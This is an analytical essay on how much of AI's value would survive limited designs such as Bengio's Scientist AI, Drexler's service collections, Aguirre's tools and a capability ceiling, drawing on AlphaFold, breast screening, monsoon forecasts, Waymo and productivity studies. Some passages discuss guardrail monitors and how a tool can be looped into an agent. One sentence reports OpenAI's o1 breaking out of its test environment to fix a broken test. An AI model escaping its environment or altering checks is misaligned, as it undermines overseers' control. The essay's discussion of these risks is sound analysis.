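Scientific research might lose little from this. The system could work out which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories, people could run it, and the results would improve the next round of theories. Bengio and colleagues expect this to "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", though they don't estimate by how much. They also concede that many human jobs require agency. A Scientist AI couldn't run a warehouse or spend a day repairing a company's software. Asking it for a plan of action, one of the most valuable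 kinds of advice, could also bring back some of the dangers of an agent.

A Scientist AI could also recover some of this loss by acting as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, estimating the chance that each proposed action would cause harm and blocking those above a threshold. Society would then keep the agent's work, except for any harmless actions the guardrail blocked, but would bear the possibly substantial cost of running the guardrail. Bengio says the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches, which rules out the small, cheap filters that reduced the overhead of Anthropic's classifiers.

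Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* puts its initial funding at $30 million, while Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says $40 million. Neither sum would pay for a frontier model. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to fund it at full scale.

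By January 2026 he had become much more confident that people can build AI without hidden goals, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (2026). He also acknowledged that most leading laboratories were still betting on agents, under pressure to make quick profits and cut costs.

In July, LawZero published a mathematical case that the design is safe, summarised in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The central condition is that training rewards the system only for how well its hypotheses explain the data, never for what its answers cause in the world. To do serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and nothing in the training pushes it towards that. The researchers conclude that, under stated conditions, the chance of producing a dangerous system this way is extremely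 small. If the system needs to search the web or use other tools, separate code that people can audit does it.

These results concern safety. It is much less clear how well a full-sized Scientist AI would predict, because researchers have tried the underlying methods only on narrow subjects and with networks far smaller than frontier models. In November 2026, Be Giant said researchers were still building the system.

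### A collection of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, doubts that general intelligence requires a single system. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a large collection of AI services. Each does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with limited time and computing, and then stops. Some services develop new ones, so the collection can take on new kinds of work without any one service becoming an all-purpose agent.

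Drexler's proposal gives up a single system that carries its goals and knowledge from one task to the next. He doesn't think this loses much value. The essayist Gwern Branwen, who disagrees with him, summarizes Drexler's position in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* as the view that narrow tools will outcompete agents economically despite the advantages of agency. If so, the retained share of value is close to 100%, and developers would choose the safer design even if no law required it.

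Developers have moved only partly in this direction. They split large jobs among several AI systems, but these are often copies of one general model with different instructions. A harder problem for Drexler's proposal is who coordinates the services. If people do it, they may become the slowest part of the process. But if an AI service plans months ahead and directs all the others, the whole collection might have the autonomy, generality and intelligence that the individual services lack.

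### Would people lose "surprisingly little"?

Aguirre makes the most explicit case that a limited design keeps most of AI's value. He first claims that people have used only a small part of what existing systems can do. This is better evidence that limited AI would be valuable than that it would keep most of the value of unrestricted AI, which would have untapped uses too. The limits themselves may also cause some of the underuse. If a firm makes little use of AI because fitting it into the firm's work takes months of staff time, an agent that could do the fitting would add value that a tool could not.

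Aguirre points out that many of the most capable systems are narrow, including those that recognise speech, play games and make scientific predictions. AlphaFold is a famous example. But these successes come from fields with plenty of data and a clear measure of success, and running a hospital or choosing which disease to study offers neither. Aguirre replies that designers can also build systems between totally narrow and fully general AI. This is true, but each step towards generality brings a system closer to the kind he wants to ban.

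Aguirre then argues that AI can assist the experts society already has. He says nuclear physics doesn't need an artificial physicist because there are plenty of human ones who would do better work with better tools. This argument is persuasive if experts spend most of their time on work that tools can take over. It is weaker in fields with a shortage of experts, since a country with few radiologists gets more from a system that can read scans alone than from one that makes each radiologist a bit faster.

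His last argument is that even if AGI has some enormous benefit that tools can't deliver, people can wait until they know how to build it safely, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". Of the four arguments, this one adds the most to the share of AI's value that is kept, because the benefit would be delayed rather than permanently lost. But it holds only if people eventually learn how to guarantee safety and then lift the ban.

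The word "almost" leaves out everyone who dies waiting for the slower cures that Aguirre concedes. His answer is that medical advances would be of little use if AI led to global war or the collapse of society. That may justify the wait, but it's an argument about risk, and it doesn't make the loss any smaller. (Whether waiting is the better gamble is a separate decision problem.)

Aguirre's promises of value and safety are also in tension. He thinks tools are "probably manageable" at least as long as they stay about as powerful as the best systems of March 2025. The more powerful tools have to become to deliver nearly everything people want, the less this assurance applies to them.

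### Do agents outperform tools?

Branwen's objection is that tools will lose to agents both as products and as thinkers. The economic half starts from what customers want. A traveller wants to be at the destination, and directions are only a substitute. People who must approve each step also slow the work down. If they account for a share h of the time a process takes, and AI makes everything else s times faster, the whole process becomes

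1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. In Branwen's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a stock-trading system's decisions, so no improvement in the software can make it more than twice as fast.

The formula also shows how the retained share can shrink as AI improves. Suppose people's work takes up 10% of a process's time. If AI doubles the speed of the rest, the whole process runs 1.8 times as fast. That is 91% of the twofold speedup from full automation, assuming AI could speed up the human part equally. If AI makes the rest 100 times as fast, the whole process runs about 9 times as fast, or 9% of the fully automated speed. A ninefold gain is still very large, and removing the people who approve decisions would do little to shorten a clinical trial.

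People who supervise an AI can make its work worse as well as slower. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which teams of humans and computers compete. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves. Later the humans mainly picked among the computer's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games. But chess has fixed rules and an undisputed winner. A person who supervises an AI in a law firm or a ministry may still know things that the system doesn't, such as what the client wants.

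The other half of the objection is that agency makes a system more intelligent. Branwen argues that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. It can usually do better by choosing which data to learn from, how much computing to use on each part of a problem, and what to try next.

A system that learns from random examples may need on the order of 1,000 of them to find the exact cut-off point among 1,000 positions. If it can choose each example, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about ten. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, shows the benefit on a larger scale. It reached professional level by learning to predict human moves, and became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that never appeared in the human games.

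One reply is that most of these choices are made entirely inside the computer. A system doesn't need access to a bank account to pick its own training examples or think longer about a hard question. Aguirre's tools could use such methods freely. Even choosing experiments, which does affect the world, need not require an agent, since a Scientist AI would propose them and people would carry them out.

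Bengio and colleagues also compare training a Scientist AI to training a program to play Go. The rules of Go fit on a page, so a program can generate unlimited practice games without interacting with the outside world. A Scientist AI would likewise train its inference machine on examples generated by its own world model. This is harder in a field like biology, whose rules nobody can write down so briefly. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has generally worked less well where the system must first learn how its world behaves.

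Branwen's argument that an agent can always imitate a tool is sound if the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but it doesn't measure the gap in value between the two. The argument is consistent with a tool keeping 99% of an agent's value or 1%. The technical half of the objection seems to apply mainly to Karnofsky's strict tools, while the economic half applies to any design that keeps people in charge of important decisions. How much value such a design would lose depends on how many decisions really need a person.

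### Turning tools into agents

A limited design may also fail to stay limited. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could turn the system they propose into an agent. A simple program queries the system about what an agent with a certain goal would do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the next query and repeats. The loop as a whole pursues a goal, even though each answer is only a prediction. A user could connect the services in Drexler's collection in a similar way.

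The forum post *Tools want to become agents* describes a hypothetical user who asks a tool AI for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources available. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be smarter and faster than anyone else on the project, so the tool might recommend putting the AI in charge as the most effective plan.

Training can also produce agency. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training AIs to be more effective makes them behave more like agents. They mention OpenAI's model o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. They add that companies are building agents on purpose because customers want them.

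Bengio and colleagues answer several of these problems. The lack of memory makes it harder for a goal to persist inside the system. A theory containing a hidden plan would be longer, so it would get a lower weight, and it would probably also predict the data less well. Another copy of the Scientist AI could guard against deliberate misuse by checking each question and answer and blocking any that looked too dangerous. This safeguard fails if the user has a private copy and can delete the check, and Bengio and colleagues say laws and treaties are needed as well.

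Another reply, from the post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, is that agents carry the same danger, because anyone who learns to build a well-behaved agent could probably use the same methods to build a badly behaved one. On this view, the possibility of turning a tool into an agent is no reason to prefer agents. Drexler, whom the post quotes, likewise says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

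To prevent conversion, Aguirre wants strong restrictions on which systems developers may release openly, because he accepts that users can usually strip the safety measures from a model they have downloaded. Under these restrictions, a laboratory that can't send its data to an outside company, or a firm that needs to modify a model for its own work, would lose part of a tool's value even if the tool were as capable as Aguirre hopes.

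## How much value have specialised AI systems delivered?

People have used some narrow AI systems long enough for researchers to measure the benefits. The evidence is unusually good for AlphaFold and for the systems used in breast screening, weather forecasting and driverless cars. None of these systems can do anything outside its own field, and people still make the decisions in every case except driverless cars. The results mainly show how valuable these systems are on their own, rather than compared with general systems, because researchers have only recently begun to test how well general systems do the same jobs.

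### AlphaFold and protein research

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, the chemical units that make it up. The shape helps determine what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). In July 2021 Google DeepMind released a free database of hundreds of thousands of predicted shapes, which later grew to more than 200 million.

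The release created a natural experiment. Of about 570,000 well-documented proteins, only 8% were already solved, meaning that experiments had determined their shape. AlphaFold added little information about those and a lot about the rest, so Hill and Stein used the solved proteins as a comparison group. Before the release, the number of papers about each group had been growing at similar rates. Afterwards, research on the unsolved proteins rose by 16–25% relative to research on the solved ones, and the gap reached 35–40% by 2024. Papers about the unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes an unrelated cause less plausible.

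The 16–25% increase for unsolved proteins implies that protein research as a whole grew by at most about 6–14%. Before AlphaFold, each solved protein had attracted 9 to 18 times as many papers as each unsolved one, which implies that unsolved proteins accounted for roughly 40–55% of all the papers. Some scientists may also have switched from one protein to another, in which case total output rose by less.

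AlphaFold's benefits haven't visibly reached medicine yet, and new cures from it are still a projection. An early step in finding a drug is to test whether small molecules bind to a protein. Hill and Stein found no increase up to 2024 in such tests on proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly predicted. Their estimate is noisy, and the public data leave out much of what drug companies do. They tentatively suggest that knowing a protein's shape isn't enough, because scientists must first learn what the protein does and whether it matters in a disease.

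*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025) found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted experimentally determined structures at a 45–49% higher rate than a baseline of other structural biologists. Hill and Stein, however, found that the total number of these structures barely changed. Both results could be true if the most productive scientists were the most likely to adopt AlphaFold, as other research cited by Hill and Stein suggests. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that they can't fully separate the tool's effect from differences between the researchers who chose it and those who didn't.

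AlphaFold made some experiments easier. Scientists who use X-rays to study a protein can save time by starting from a similar known shape. For proteins with no known relative, just under half of X-ray studies had used this shortcut, and the proportion rose by 21 percentage points once AlphaFold's predictions could serve as the starting shape.

Nobody would have paid for most of the experiments that 200 million predictions would stand in for, and a prediction can't replace every experiment. Multiplying 200 million by $100,000 to get a benefit of $20 trillion would therefore be an overestimate. Hill and Stein don't estimate the monetary value of the extra research.

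### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the MASAI trial, software decided whether each image needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists spot possible cancers. It did nothing else, and a radiologist still read every image.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or the standard method. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect who chose the technology.

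The main test was whether AI led to more interval cancers, which doctors find between screenings. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, a press release carried by ecancer, describes this as a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and the result showed this, but it didn't establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

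The saving in labour is clearer. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, reports that the AI group needed 44% less reading, or about 112 readings per 100 women instead of 200. Screening with AI also found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without AI.

Those 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 are hard to value. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some would have been found later, perhaps at a worse stage, and others might never have caused harm. The panel is optimistic because most were small, invasive cancers that hadn't reached the lymph nodes, but a figure for lives saved would still be a projection.

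Success in one screening programme also doesn't guarantee success in the next. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both detection rates are lower than in Sweden, partly because the study also counted cancers that appeared later, over 39 months of follow-up. When the researchers ran the system at 12 working sites, without letting it influence care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold for flagging a scan.

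### Monsoon forecasts

Planting just before a dry spell can ruin a crop. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted AI-based monsoon forecasts, up to four weeks ahead, to about 38 million farmers in 13 states, according to ChiniMandi's *Government’s first-of-its-kind AI-based weather forecasting program for agriculture, reaching 3.8 crore farmers*. The models predicted only the weather, and farmers decided whether to plant, wait, buy more seed or switch crops.

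Researchers compared several forecasting models and found that one from Google and one from the European weather centre predicted the monsoon best, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. They then blended the two with India's historical rainfall records. That year the monsoon stalled on its way north. The blended forecast predicted the pause, and farmers had received no other warning of it. The result is impressive, but the monsoon comes only once a year, so one season is little evidence of how often such forecasts will be right.

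Of the four cases, only this one has an estimate in money. The Innovation Commission's *Weather Forecasts* (2025) estimates that the forecasts are worth up to $141 to each farmer and cost less than half a cent per farmer to send. Sending them to all 38 million farmers therefore cost less than $190,000, not counting the cost of developing the models and testing the messages.

Multiplying $141 by 38 million would exaggerate the benefit, because $141 is the top of the range and many farmers may have ignored the message or had no reason to change their plans. But if the average gain were only 1% of $141, the total would be about $54 million, nearly 300 times the cost of sending the messages. The commission is based at the university whose researchers built the forecast, so an independent measurement of harvests or incomes would be more convincing.

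### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have far more autonomy than the other three systems, since nobody approves each turn. But they can only drive, and only in places their operator has prepared for. The best data come from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

Comparing these cars with people is difficult because companies report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, therefore counted only crashes that a driver would probably have had to report to the police. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is about 1.3 crashes per million miles, 68% below the rate of about 4 for human drivers in the same places.

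The cars had some advantages. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human* points out that they mostly used slower streets, where crashes tend to be less severe, and drove nearly half their miles without passengers, which left fewer people to injure. They also stayed off highways, but this probably didn't lower their crash rate, because highways usually have fewer crashes per mile.

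Waymo's more recent figures cover about 271 million miles up to June 2026. The company calculates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about 3 crashes instead of 58. Having fewer people in the cars can't explain all of the difference, since Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

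If Waymo's figures are right, even a perfect driver could have prevented only three more of those 58 serious crashes, so on these streets the narrow system already delivers about 95% of the safety benefit that any AI could. How much more value the cars deliver depends mostly on whether they can work as well on highways, in snow and in the countryside. Estimates of the lives they would save nationwide assume that they can. Breast screening leaves more room for improvement, since AI-supported readers still missed about a fifth of cancers.

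### Can specialised systems replace general ones?

General models have started to compete with specialised ones in protein science. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins and designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to them. A specialised model then proposed the amino-acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which candidates to make.

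Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) reports that 35 of 322 candidate proteins tested in the laboratory (10.9%) bound to their targets. More than half of those 35 bound to the same target. The hit rate falls within the 10–15% that Anthropic calls typical of the field. The original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported a higher rate, but such rates depend heavily on how strictly researchers filter candidates before testing. Since specialised models did part of the work, the experiment is better evidence for combining general and specialised models than for replacing one with the other.

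Computer tests show a clearer difference between them. The table compares OpenAI's best internal research model with a specialised system on each task. The first two rows come from Infobae and the third from HeadTopics' *GPT-6シリーズが生物学に特化したAIなしでタンパク質を設計できることが判明*.

| Task | General model | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Build a protein around a required feature (share that pass) | 43.7% | 27.8% |
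| Design a protein with a given overall shape (share that pass) | 18.9% | 17.1% |
| Predict a protein's shape from its sequence (1 is a perfect match) | 0.38 | 0.93 |

GPT-6.2, a general model, matches or beats specialised models at protein design but is far behind AlphaFold at predicting protein shapes. General models are catching up, as GPT-5.6 scored 0.16 on shape prediction and GPT-6.2 scored 0.26. Martin Pačesa, a structural biologist quoted in Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI: GPT-6.2 AI Helped Design Proteins That Bound to Targets*, expects specialised models to keep an edge on most individual tasks.

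The general models' clearest advantage is flexibility. Engineers may have to modify or retrain a specialised model before it can take a new kind of information. With GPT-6.2, researchers could switch tasks by rewriting the prompt. A society that relied only on specialised tools could keep most of the performance on established tasks but lose time whenever a scientist had an unusual question.

Adding a specialised skill to a general model can also weaken its general abilities. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a general language model to work with a component that predicts protein shapes. The model's score on 350 general questions fell from 77.4% to 70.3%, or about 25 fewer correct answers. Better training might avoid this loss, but leaving the general model unchanged and letting it call a separate protein tool would also avoid it.

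Most of AI's ability in medical diagnosis comes from general models, although it looks like another success for specialised AI. Microsoft's MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act as a medical team, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and debating the diagnosis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that MAI-DxO was right on 83.2% of 304 very hard published cases, while physicians were right on 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%.

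GPT-5, a general model, scored 78.9% on the hard cases when Microsoft gave it only a short prompt, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. So GPT-5 accounted for about 43 points of MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over the physicians, and the specialised system around it added only four. That system also cut the estimated cost of each case from $8,400 to about $5,400. It raised GPT-5.5's score more, from 72% to almost 87%, but made little difference on the emergency cases, according to Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica*. A rule against general models would therefore remove most of MAI-DxO's advantage. Requiring a doctor to approve every test would slow diagnosis but needn't make it less accurate.

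Neither comparison shows how much patients would gain. The physicians were generalists working alone, but cases this hard would normally go to specialists or a team. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* adds that the emergency cases came only from patients with a clear complaint and a final diagnosis. If a record didn't contain the answer to a question, the simulation could make one up. Microsoft plans a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

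### Why the famous successes can mislead

AlphaFold is famous because it worked, and its creators won a Nobel Prize. Many less successful scientific tools may have disappeared without anyone studying them. The examples people remember therefore reflect selection bias and are not a fair sample of all the systems that developers built.

Studying only successful systems can greatly overstate the return on investment. Suppose developers build 100 specialised systems at $10 million each. Five of them produce $300 million each in benefits, and the other 95 produce nothing. Anyone who studies only the five will find a return of 30 times the cost. Across all 100, the benefits are $1.5 billion on a cost of $1 billion, a return of 1.5 times. Nobody has a complete enough list of real projects to do this calculation properly.

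The famous systems also worked on problems that were unusually well suited to AI. AlphaFold had good data, and Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* describes its problem as a bottleneck for its field, with a huge number of possible answers. In medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI has the well-defined job of spotting something in an image.

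People can also underestimate specialised AI because few people write about systems such as spam filters and fraud detection, which do useful work every day. So the famous cases probably overstate the value of an average system, but they don't set an upper limit on the total value of specialised systems.

Even a typical gain on one task wouldn't imply a similar gain for the whole economy. If reading mammograms accounted for 10% of the cost of a screening programme, 44% less reading would cut the total by 4.4%, before the cost of the software. The rest of the money would still go on staff, scanners, appointments and follow-up tests.

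## How much value would remain if general AI stopped at today's level?

A ceiling at today's level would stop developers from training any general AI model more capable than the best ones available in December 2026. Companies could still sell those models, run more copies of them and build new products around them. People would keep their chatbots and coding agents, which they would lose if only specialised tools were allowed. Imagining that everyone complied with such a ceiling is useful because it separates the value of existing AI from the value of AI that nobody has built yet. Among real proposals, the most detailed plan for a halt would set the ceiling well above today's level, and critics of a bill in the US Congress say that bill would set one below it.

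### What people gain from AI now

Studies of people at work give the most direct evidence. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their company gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced agents improved most, while the best became slightly faster but slightly less accurate. Noy and Zhang (2023) ran a randomised experiment in which professionals wrote short documents such as press releases. Those with access to ChatGPT took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher.

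The support agents' assistant used a version of GPT-3, and Noy and Zhang's writers used an early ChatGPT. Both models are years out of date, so these gains would remain even if AI were limited to models far less capable than today's best.

But both studies looked at short tasks with clear goals. In 2025 the research group METR found the opposite with 16 experienced programmers, who took 19% longer with AI on large projects they already knew well. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, but the programmers' mistake is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people to estimate their own gains. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap among American firms, whose executives perceived larger improvements than the measurements showed.

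Another approach is to ask users how much they would need to be paid to go without AI. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) offered representative samples of American adults money to give up all AI chatbots for a month. The smallest sum a person will accept measures their consumer surplus, the value they get beyond the price. A subscriber who gets $60 of value from a month of use and pays $20 for it should accept anything over $40, since giving up the chatbot also saves the fee.

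The average amount users would accept to give up AI for a month rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026, while the number of adult users grew from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying 115 million users by $124.50 and by 12 months gives a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion. That is about 0.5% of American output. This estimate leaves out employers' gains, but it may also be too high, because people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it.

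Users' valuations varied widely around the average. The median was only $11.40, so half of users would give up chatbots for a month for that much or less. Even if everyone in that half had asked for the full $11.40, they would account for less than 5% of the total surplus. Most of the measured value goes to a minority of users, so how much value would be lost under a ceiling depends heavily on whether that minority needs better models.

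Revenue measures what customers pay, and it has grown much faster than consumer surplus. Collis and Brynjolfsson, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), put the 2024 surplus at $97 billion, when four leading providers earned about $7 billion from generative AI in the United States. By July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year worldwide. The two revenue figures cover different companies and markets, but those differences are far too small to explain the increase. Some of this spending may depend on customers expecting AI to improve, though. A company might pay to reorganise its work around agents this year partly because it expects better ones next year.

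### Why the national accounts show so little

Economists have struggled to find these gains in statistics for the whole economy. Many people use chatbots for free, and RAND notes that GDP largely overlooks the benefit of free services. Jason Furman, a former chief economic adviser to President Obama, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

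Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock-market boom. The first figure is small because most of the equipment is imported. Both figures measure the effect of spending on AI and of feeling richer because of it. They exclude anything the AI does once it is running, so we can't use them to judge how useful it is.

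Labour productivity growth rose from about 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% since 2022. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* attributes this mainly to firms shedding workers they had kept on during the pandemic. Making the same amount in fewer hours raises output per hour even without new technology. The industries most exposed to AI didn't improve more than others, although the detailed figures stop in 2024, before most of the growth in AI revenue. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, reads the revised figures published by March 2026 as a first sign of gains from AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) still judge the effect small and think most of the pickup has causes that predate generative AI.

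Besides forgoing the benefits of better models, a ceiling might slow economic growth, because investors have paid for data centres and shares partly in the expectation that AI will keep improving. In Furman's simulation, an end to the building boom and the loss of the AI stock gains would take about half a percentage point off American growth in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Half a point is roughly $170 billion, as much as the consumer surplus from chatbots in a year. The actual loss under a ceiling would probably be smaller, because companies would still need data centres to serve their customers.

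### Why the value could keep growing

Today's gains are a poor guide to what today's models could eventually deliver. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explain why in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish inventing new AI methods from developing products that use them, and both from adoption, when people and firms start using the products. Adoption spreads through a wider social process called diffusion, which can require new laws, habits and ways of organising a firm. A ceiling stops only the inventions that would make models more capable, so product development, adoption and diffusion could continue.

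Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers. According to Senate testimony by Rinehart (2026), electricity overtook steam in American manufacturing only around 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s.

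Firms are also at an early stage with AI, although surveys disagree about how early. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports from census data that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 senior managers in four countries, in which 69% of businesses said they used it. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This is compatible with either figure, because a firm can count as a user if one employee uses a chatbot.

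The share of working time in which people use AI is more informative. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but only for 0.5–3.5% of all work hours. The researchers estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125–0.875%, which implies a gain of about 25% in the hours when people used AI. If AI of the same quality spread to 20% of work hours, the same 25% gain would raise overall productivity by about 5%. For the United States, that would be worth about $1.7 trillion a year, ten times the current consumer surplus from chatbots.

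This is an illustration, and it could be too high or too low. People probably adopt AI first where it helps most, so later uses may save less than 25%. But the 25% comes from 2024 models, and today's are much better.

Even if today's AI spread very successfully, the 5% gain could be anywhere from a substantial to a negligible share of what unrestricted AI would add. The most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* has GDP 32% higher by 2030, and 5% is about a sixth of that gain. Russell's tenfold increase in world output is a 900% gain, and 5% is less than a hundredth of that.

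Economists also disagree about the absolute value. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, who wrote in 2024 that very large economic gains were hard to get from the tasks AI models were then meant to do. Brynjolfsson sees the potential for "massive productivity gains". Acemoglu's argument counts against expecting AI frozen at today's level to transform the economy, though he was writing about much weaker models.

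Falling prices would also add value if AI capabilities stopped improving. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a job that takes $10 of computing today would cost about 37 cents in three years. A company that now has an AI check a sample of its invoices could afford to check them all. Competition would also push prices down. The Singapore Consensus puts models that anyone can download 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. If the frontier stood still and these models kept improving at the same pace, they would catch up within about a year.

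Prices would keep falling this way only if the ceiling allowed research on efficiency, which would make the ceiling harder to enforce. If a method runs today's model with a third of the computing power, developers can often use it to train a stronger model with the same computing power as before. Regulators would need to test what new models can do, because a limit on the size of training runs would allow more capable models every year.

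The value of wider AI adoption also depends on why firms have been slow to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had learned from decisions that doctors wouldn't yet have made when the tool was needed. Better testing could catch a mistake like that without a more capable model.

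If driverless car technology had been frozen halfway through its development, cities would have had very little to adopt. Developers needed more than two decades because each improvement let the cars drive in harder conditions, which produced the data for the next improvement. A ceiling on AI capabilities could similarly lock in the mistakes that keep some firms from using agents. Engineers could add checks and better software around the same model, but nobody knows how much that would help.

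Stopping general AI at today's level may reduce economic output only slightly in the short run. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists expect AI to be much more capable by 2030 but don't expect dramatically different economic results, partly because they expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly. If they are right, going without those extra capabilities would barely change the economy of 2030, though it could matter a great deal by 2050.

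Even some people who expect superintelligence soon think AI would change a lot if it stopped improving today. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who heads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, guessed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the next 20 years would still bring a change as big as the internet if AI progress stopped completely. His reason was that people have hardly begun to explore what existing models can do. Semafor likewise argues that current capabilities could drive years of growth once there are enough data centres. These are informed guesses, and no one has modelled the scenario in enough detail to estimate the value reliably.

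### Which tasks need the newest models?

Most requests to chatbots look undemanding. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Deming and colleagues used software to classify a large sample of conversations from consumer accounts. Nearly 80% of the conversations were about practical advice, information or writing, and only about 4% of messages were about computer programming. Two-thirds of the writing requests asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied, which an older model can usually do well.

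However, the study classified requests by topic and didn't test which model each one needed. A question about a headache and one about a rare drug interaction both count as practical advice. The study also left out business accounts and the programs that companies build on the models, where long and difficult tasks are probably more common.

Developers' advice offers some evidence that most tasks don't need the best model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it recommended the weaker Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work. A customer who follows that advice would lose nothing on that work today if Fable disappeared. But Opus 5.5 is also a recent model, so the advice doesn't support a ceiling set a year or two earlier.

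Customers' choices, however, suggest that they value the newest abilities. Carollo and colleagues report that fewer than 6% of American consumers who use AI use open models, and that fewer than 6% of businesses in one dataset pay for the platforms associated with them. If people were content with slightly older abilities, more of them would probably switch, though they may have other reasons to stay, such as convenience, security or distrust of Chinese developers. Open models' share has recently grown a lot on services that let programmers route each request to the cheapest suitable model. These users know the technology well and pay for every request, so their choices may be better evidence of what a task needs.

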